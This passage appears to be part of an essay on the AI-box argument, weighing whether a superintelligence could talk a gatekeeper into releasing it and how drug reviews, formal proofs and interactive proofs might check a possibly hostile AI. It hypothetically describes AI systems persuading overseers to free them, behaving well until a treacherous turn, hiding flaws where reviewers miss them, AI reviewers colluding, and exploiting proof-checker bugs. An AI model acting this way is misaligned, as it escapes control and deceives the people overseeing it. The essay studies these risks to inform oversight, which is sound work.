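In the usual story, Tom would open the box to save his sister. Lemoine seems to have acted for LaMDA's benefit rather than his own, which suggests another motive. Tom prides himself on being fair, so if he came to believe that the AI was a person whom his employer had locked up without a trial, he might feel obliged to help it even if it had nothing to offer him. He would have no way to check a claim that the AI can suffer, because there is no agreed test for that, whereas a promised cure can be tested in a laboratory.

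A laboratory could remove some of this pressure by treating the AI in a way that Tom could defend. 量子位 reports that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists, and that it interviews models before retiring them. A gatekeeper who knew that nobody was going to delete the AI would have less reason to rescue it. The AI could still say that the box itself was cruel, so the laboratory could let Tom take that complaint to somebody independent, which would give him an alternative to opening the box. That might not satisfy him, since Lemoine went public even though Google investigated his claims.

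## Whether the argument proves too much

If a superintelligence could talk anyone into opening the box, it could presumably also talk a chemist into making a poison or a minister into starting a war. Some critics doubt the argument because it seems to prove that people could never safely read anything a superintelligence wrote.

### From one act to every act

In its strongest form, the premise is that a superintelligence could find words to get any person to do anything. The forum post *ai box question* comes close to this claim. It says that even through a text-only terminal, a superintelligence "could do anything to a human", including cause extreme suffering with a word. If so, reading any of the AI's output is unsafe, because even an answer about malaria could contain the dangerous words. No human check on AI could work either, because every check ends with a person reading something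 and making a decision. Our present opinions about AI would also be suspect, because if the right words can make anyone believe anything, finding an argument convincing is a poor sign that it is true.

The strong claim is narrower because it is only about releasing the AI. But its proponents mostly rely on a more general claim, that human minds are full of weaknesses we don't understand. People would have the same weaknesses when judging a drug or a tax law, so anyone who believes the strong claim for this reason is committed to most of the wider premise.

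The worry about our present opinions is the least convincing part of the objection. Humans wrote today's arguments about AI, and the premise doesn't cover how persuasive humans are. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI recommends judging the arguments rather than the psychology of the people who believe them. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who doubted the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. MIRI's advice is good for Yudkowsky's arguments, because his critics are clever too and have had more than twenty years to look for mistakes.

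It would be bad advice about a superintelligence's arguments, because a superintelligence could make a false conclusion sound as good as a true one.

### How much an unwelcome conclusion should count

A statement can't be more probable than something it implies. The wide premise implies that every human check on a superintelligence would fail, so someone who gives that only a 20% chance can't consistently be more than 20% sure of the premise. If they are more sure than that, they could either lower their confidence in the premise or raise the 20%. They should raise it if they chose it because the alternative would be terrible. If they chose it because people have often managed to check the work of cleverer people, they have some evidence for it, though none that involves a superintelligence.

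Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), faces the same choice about a different means of escape. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during testing and shows its real aims only once people can no longer stop it. Danaher compares this warning with the sceptical theists' reply to critics of religion. The critics point to suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons we can't grasp. By that reasoning, someone who finds a dying child tied to a tree can't be sure whether to help, since the child's suffering might also serve a greater good.

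Bostrom's warning raises a similar problem. If good behaviour can't show that an AI is safe, then, as Danaher points out, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been a superintelligence waiting for a chance to act. Danaher leaves open whether this is absurd and Bostrom should revise the idea, or whether Bostrom is right and everybody should stop AI research at once. But Danaher complains that people in this debate treat outlandish possibilities as serious threats merely because they are possible.

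He also likens Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The comparison seems unfair, because an AI that wants release has a good reason to behave well while people are testing it, and the sun has no such motive.

But Danaher's complaint about standards does apply to the strong claim. Its defenders tend to go from "nobody can rule out that such words exist" to "such words exist for everyone". The claim's consequences don't refute it, but they are a good reason to demand much better evidence than the fact that nobody can rule such words out.

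### What would count against it

When a human fails to persuade a gatekeeper, proponents can say the human wasn't clever enough. If a superintelligence failed, they could say it needed more time or was pretending to be bad at persuasion. Critics conclude that no failed escape attempt could count against the strong claim that a boxed superintelligence would talk its way out.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though their target is its claim that AIs will have alien goals, not anything about boxes. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but we don't take that possibility seriously without specific evidence. A prison guard might take it seriously if the cookies came from a prisoner. Barnett et al. ask only that a theory about future AI also predict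 something about the AI we have now, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof, and this is a reasonable request.

Experiments could not settle the strong claim that a superintelligence could persuade anyone. Even after many failures, some untried message might still have worked, and successes could not prove the claim because it covers everybody. The critics' claim that some people would hold out against any message is untestable for much the same reasons.

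The weak claim is easier to test. It implied that AI would overtake skilled human persuaders as it improved, and the experiment with debaters could have shown otherwise. Researchers could also partly test the strong claim by having better and better models try to persuade trained gatekeepers. If the share who held out fell from 95% to 60% and then to 10%, the strong claim would look more plausible. If it fell to 85% and stayed there through several much better models, the claim would look less plausible, though a defender could still hope that the next model would succeed. The test would be fairer if proponents said beforehand which result they expect.

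They should also count failures in the AI-box games by the same rule as successes. In the earlier example, the reported wins raised someone's confidence in the middle claim from 50% to about 56%. On the same assumptions, there was a 10% chance of no wins at all if the claim was true and a 30% chance if it was false. So if nobody had ever won, this person's confidence should have dropped to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 25%.

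A proponent who would have shrugged off a complete lack of wins has no right to count the wins as evidence.

### Why the AI would bother with Tom

An AI that could cure cancer from inside a sealed computer, or reconstruct its gatekeeper's brain from his typing, seems like it could also escape without his help. Some critics say that the gatekeeper makes no difference in these stories, because the powers people imagine for the AI already guarantee its escape.

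Proponents can answer that an AI able to do one astonishing thing may not be able to do another. A brilliant surgeon in a locked cell can't cut through the wall, but she can offer to operate on the guard's daughter. The AI might likewise be able to design a cure using only thought and the data it has, but escaping on its own would require a connection that the box blocks, so it would still need Tom.

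The charge works better against stories in which the AI learns a great deal from very little. Thousands of people could have typed the same few pages as Tom, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from those pages alone which of them he was.

An article in The Spectator suggests that an AI that had to trick, bribe or seduce people would be showing its weakness, because we could still shut it down unless it had talked us out of that too. According to the article, Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, though they describe other ways for it to get out. The persuasion argument matters most during that early period, and nobody knows how long it would last.

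Critics should be careful with this charge, because even if it is right, the box is no safer. If the AI can escape without Tom's help, the argument about persuading him is unnecessary, but the box has still failed.

### Getting the aims right first

Some proponents accept that people can't safely use anything a hostile superintelligence writes, and see this as the point of the argument. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can't give an AI hands that work only for good purposes. They think people might in principle build a superintelligence that wants good outcomes, but they don't think people could box a hostile one and still get good outcomes from it. In MIRI's 2022 list, Yudkowsky adds that an AI that understands its situation can deceive people by choosing what it shows them, so they can't learn its aims by watching how it behaves.

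This answer is consistent, but it requires developers to get the AI's aims right before anyone talks to it. Somebody then has to judge whether they have succeeded. If that person relies on anything the AI can influence, such as its answers to questions about its values, the AI could still talk its way out. The developers would need evidence that the AI can't influence, perhaps from examining its inner workings or studying weaker systems.

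If people can get such evidence about the AI's aims, they may also be able to get it about some of its answers. A proponent who concludes that no human check could ever work also gives up hope of checking the AI's aims.

### Falling back on the middle claim

Other proponents defend only the middle claim, which needs just one gatekeeper to give way. This claim doesn't imply that every page of output would be deadly to every reader. If one gatekeeper in twenty would open the box, then perhaps one reviewer in twenty would approve a bad drug. Human review would sometimes fail, as it does now when auditors miss a fraud, which is not an absurd conclusion.

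The middle claim is still enough to show that some boxes fail. Suppose a lone gatekeeper has a 0.1% chance of giving way in any week. The chance that he opens the box within a month is about 0.4%, but over five years it is

1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 23%.

A laboratory might accept the first risk in order to study a new system briefly. It would be reckless to accept the second.

But the middle claim doesn't show that every box fails, since it doesn't cover a box that several people must agree to open. It also doesn't support Yudkowsky's statement in the 2022 list that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems. Someone who retreats to the middle claim to avoid the absurd consequences needs other reasons to keep making statements like his.

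The weak claim has no absurd consequences at all, but it can't show that any box would fail.

### A chemist reviews a drug

Nora, a chemist, has to decide whether the laboratory should make a cancer drug that the AI has designed. The design comes with forty pages of reasoning.

If the AI is honest, its mistakes will be scattered through those pages more or less by chance. Suppose there are ten and Nora catches 80% of them, leaving two. A second chemist who independently catches 80% of the rest would leave 0.4 on average. Review works well here, and it works better with more reviewers.

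If the AI is hostile, it needs only one flaw and can put it where Nora won't look. Her 80% detection rate comes from mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, so the laboratory can learn almost nothing from it about her chance of finding this one. A second chemist with the same training might look in all the same places.

An AI can produce well-hidden flaws without being hostile or trying to fool anyone. Suppose a company trains it by having chemists rate its designs. The AI learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, because those lower its ratings, but it has no reason to avoid the ones they overlook. After enough training, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones the chemists miss.

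She can do better by checking the drug instead of the reasoning. The laboratory can make the molecule, confirm its structure, and test it on cells, then on mice, then on patients in a trial where neither they nor their doctors know who is getting it. No argument can change how a mouse's liver responds to the drug. For the harms they cover, these tests are as good at detecting a deliberately hidden flaw as an honest mistake.

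A hostile designer would choose a harm that the tests don't cover. If the drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a death from it. If it kills people after ten years, a two-year trial will miss those deaths. So the tests limit the harm the AI can hide, but Nora still has to trust the AI about rare and delayed effects.

The AI can also persuade people when they interpret the results. If the mice fall ill, it may explain that mice break the drug down differently from people, which is sometimes true. The laboratory could prevent this by fixing the tests and the pass marks in advance, and by keeping the forty pages from the people who run the tests. But if the AI is honest, its reasoning lets Nora find mistakes before anybody gets hurt. The best way to review the design therefore depends on whether the AI is honest, which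 Nora doesn't know.

A second AI could review the first AI's design. Yudkowsky expects this to stop working once AIs can reason about each other's programs, because the reviewer might approve a bad design in return for a share of the designer's gains. This is speculation about systems far beyond today's, but it suggests that two AI reviewers, like two chemists, may not be independent.

### A proof that nobody had to read

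Some answers don't require anyone to be persuaded. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong, and that this time there was no paper to read. Alpöge published only computer code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

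The code was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called a proof checker can test every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

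None of this depended on whether Claude was honest. Nobody could have read all 17 million lines in a day, so nobody could have fallen for anything in them. (At about the same time, another mathematician's 940-page draft of a proof appeared in ordinary prose. Torres says that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.)

People still have to trust the checker, and trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that a proof can pass the checker but prove the wrong theorem. But people can write the statement themselves before they ask the AI for anything, and it is far shorter than the proof. As for the checker, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spate of bugs discovered in proof checkers in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether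 an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner hasn't seen one do this without being told to. Lean's developers now have 36 checkers to compare, including one by Breitner that comes with its own formal proof of correctness. An AI that exploited a bug would be dangerous, but it would be hacking a program rather than persuading a person.

The laboratory can go further and never show anyone the proof. The forum post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* proposes letting only the checker's verdict leave the box. It extends this to interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy program questions a powerful and untrustworthy one. Suppose the AI says two large networks are different, meaning no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checking program secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels, and asks the AI which one it was. The AI can always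 tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same. Its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

When a question has many correct answers, a hostile AI could choose the one that suited it. The post's author proposes asking for the shortest correct answer, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short, so that only one answer is acceptable. But the AI could still stay silent, and it might refuse some questions to steer people towards others. The author thinks this could make the whole plan fail.

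The larger limitation is that few important questions can be expressed as theorems. Nora can't ask for a proof that the drug is safe, because nobody knows how to state "safe for people" in a form a proof checker could use.

### Advice that somebody has to believe

Suppose the AI advises a health ministry to spend its malaria budget on a vaccine instead of bed nets. The officials can check the prices and look up the trials. They could confirm every fact in the AI's report and still make a terrible decision because it left out an important one. They could try both policies in a few districts, but they might not know for years which had saved more lives, and a trial can't settle how to weigh a child's life against an adult's.

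The advice is therefore useful only if someone believes more than they can check. The argument about persuasion fully applies to the advice, and careful fact-checking reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

When the AI argues for its own release, it is giving advice of this kind. Tom might be able to confirm every fact about the epidemic and the patients, but he can't test what the AI will do after its release without releasing it. The ministry can at least go back to bed nets the following year, whereas Tom may not be able to undo the release.
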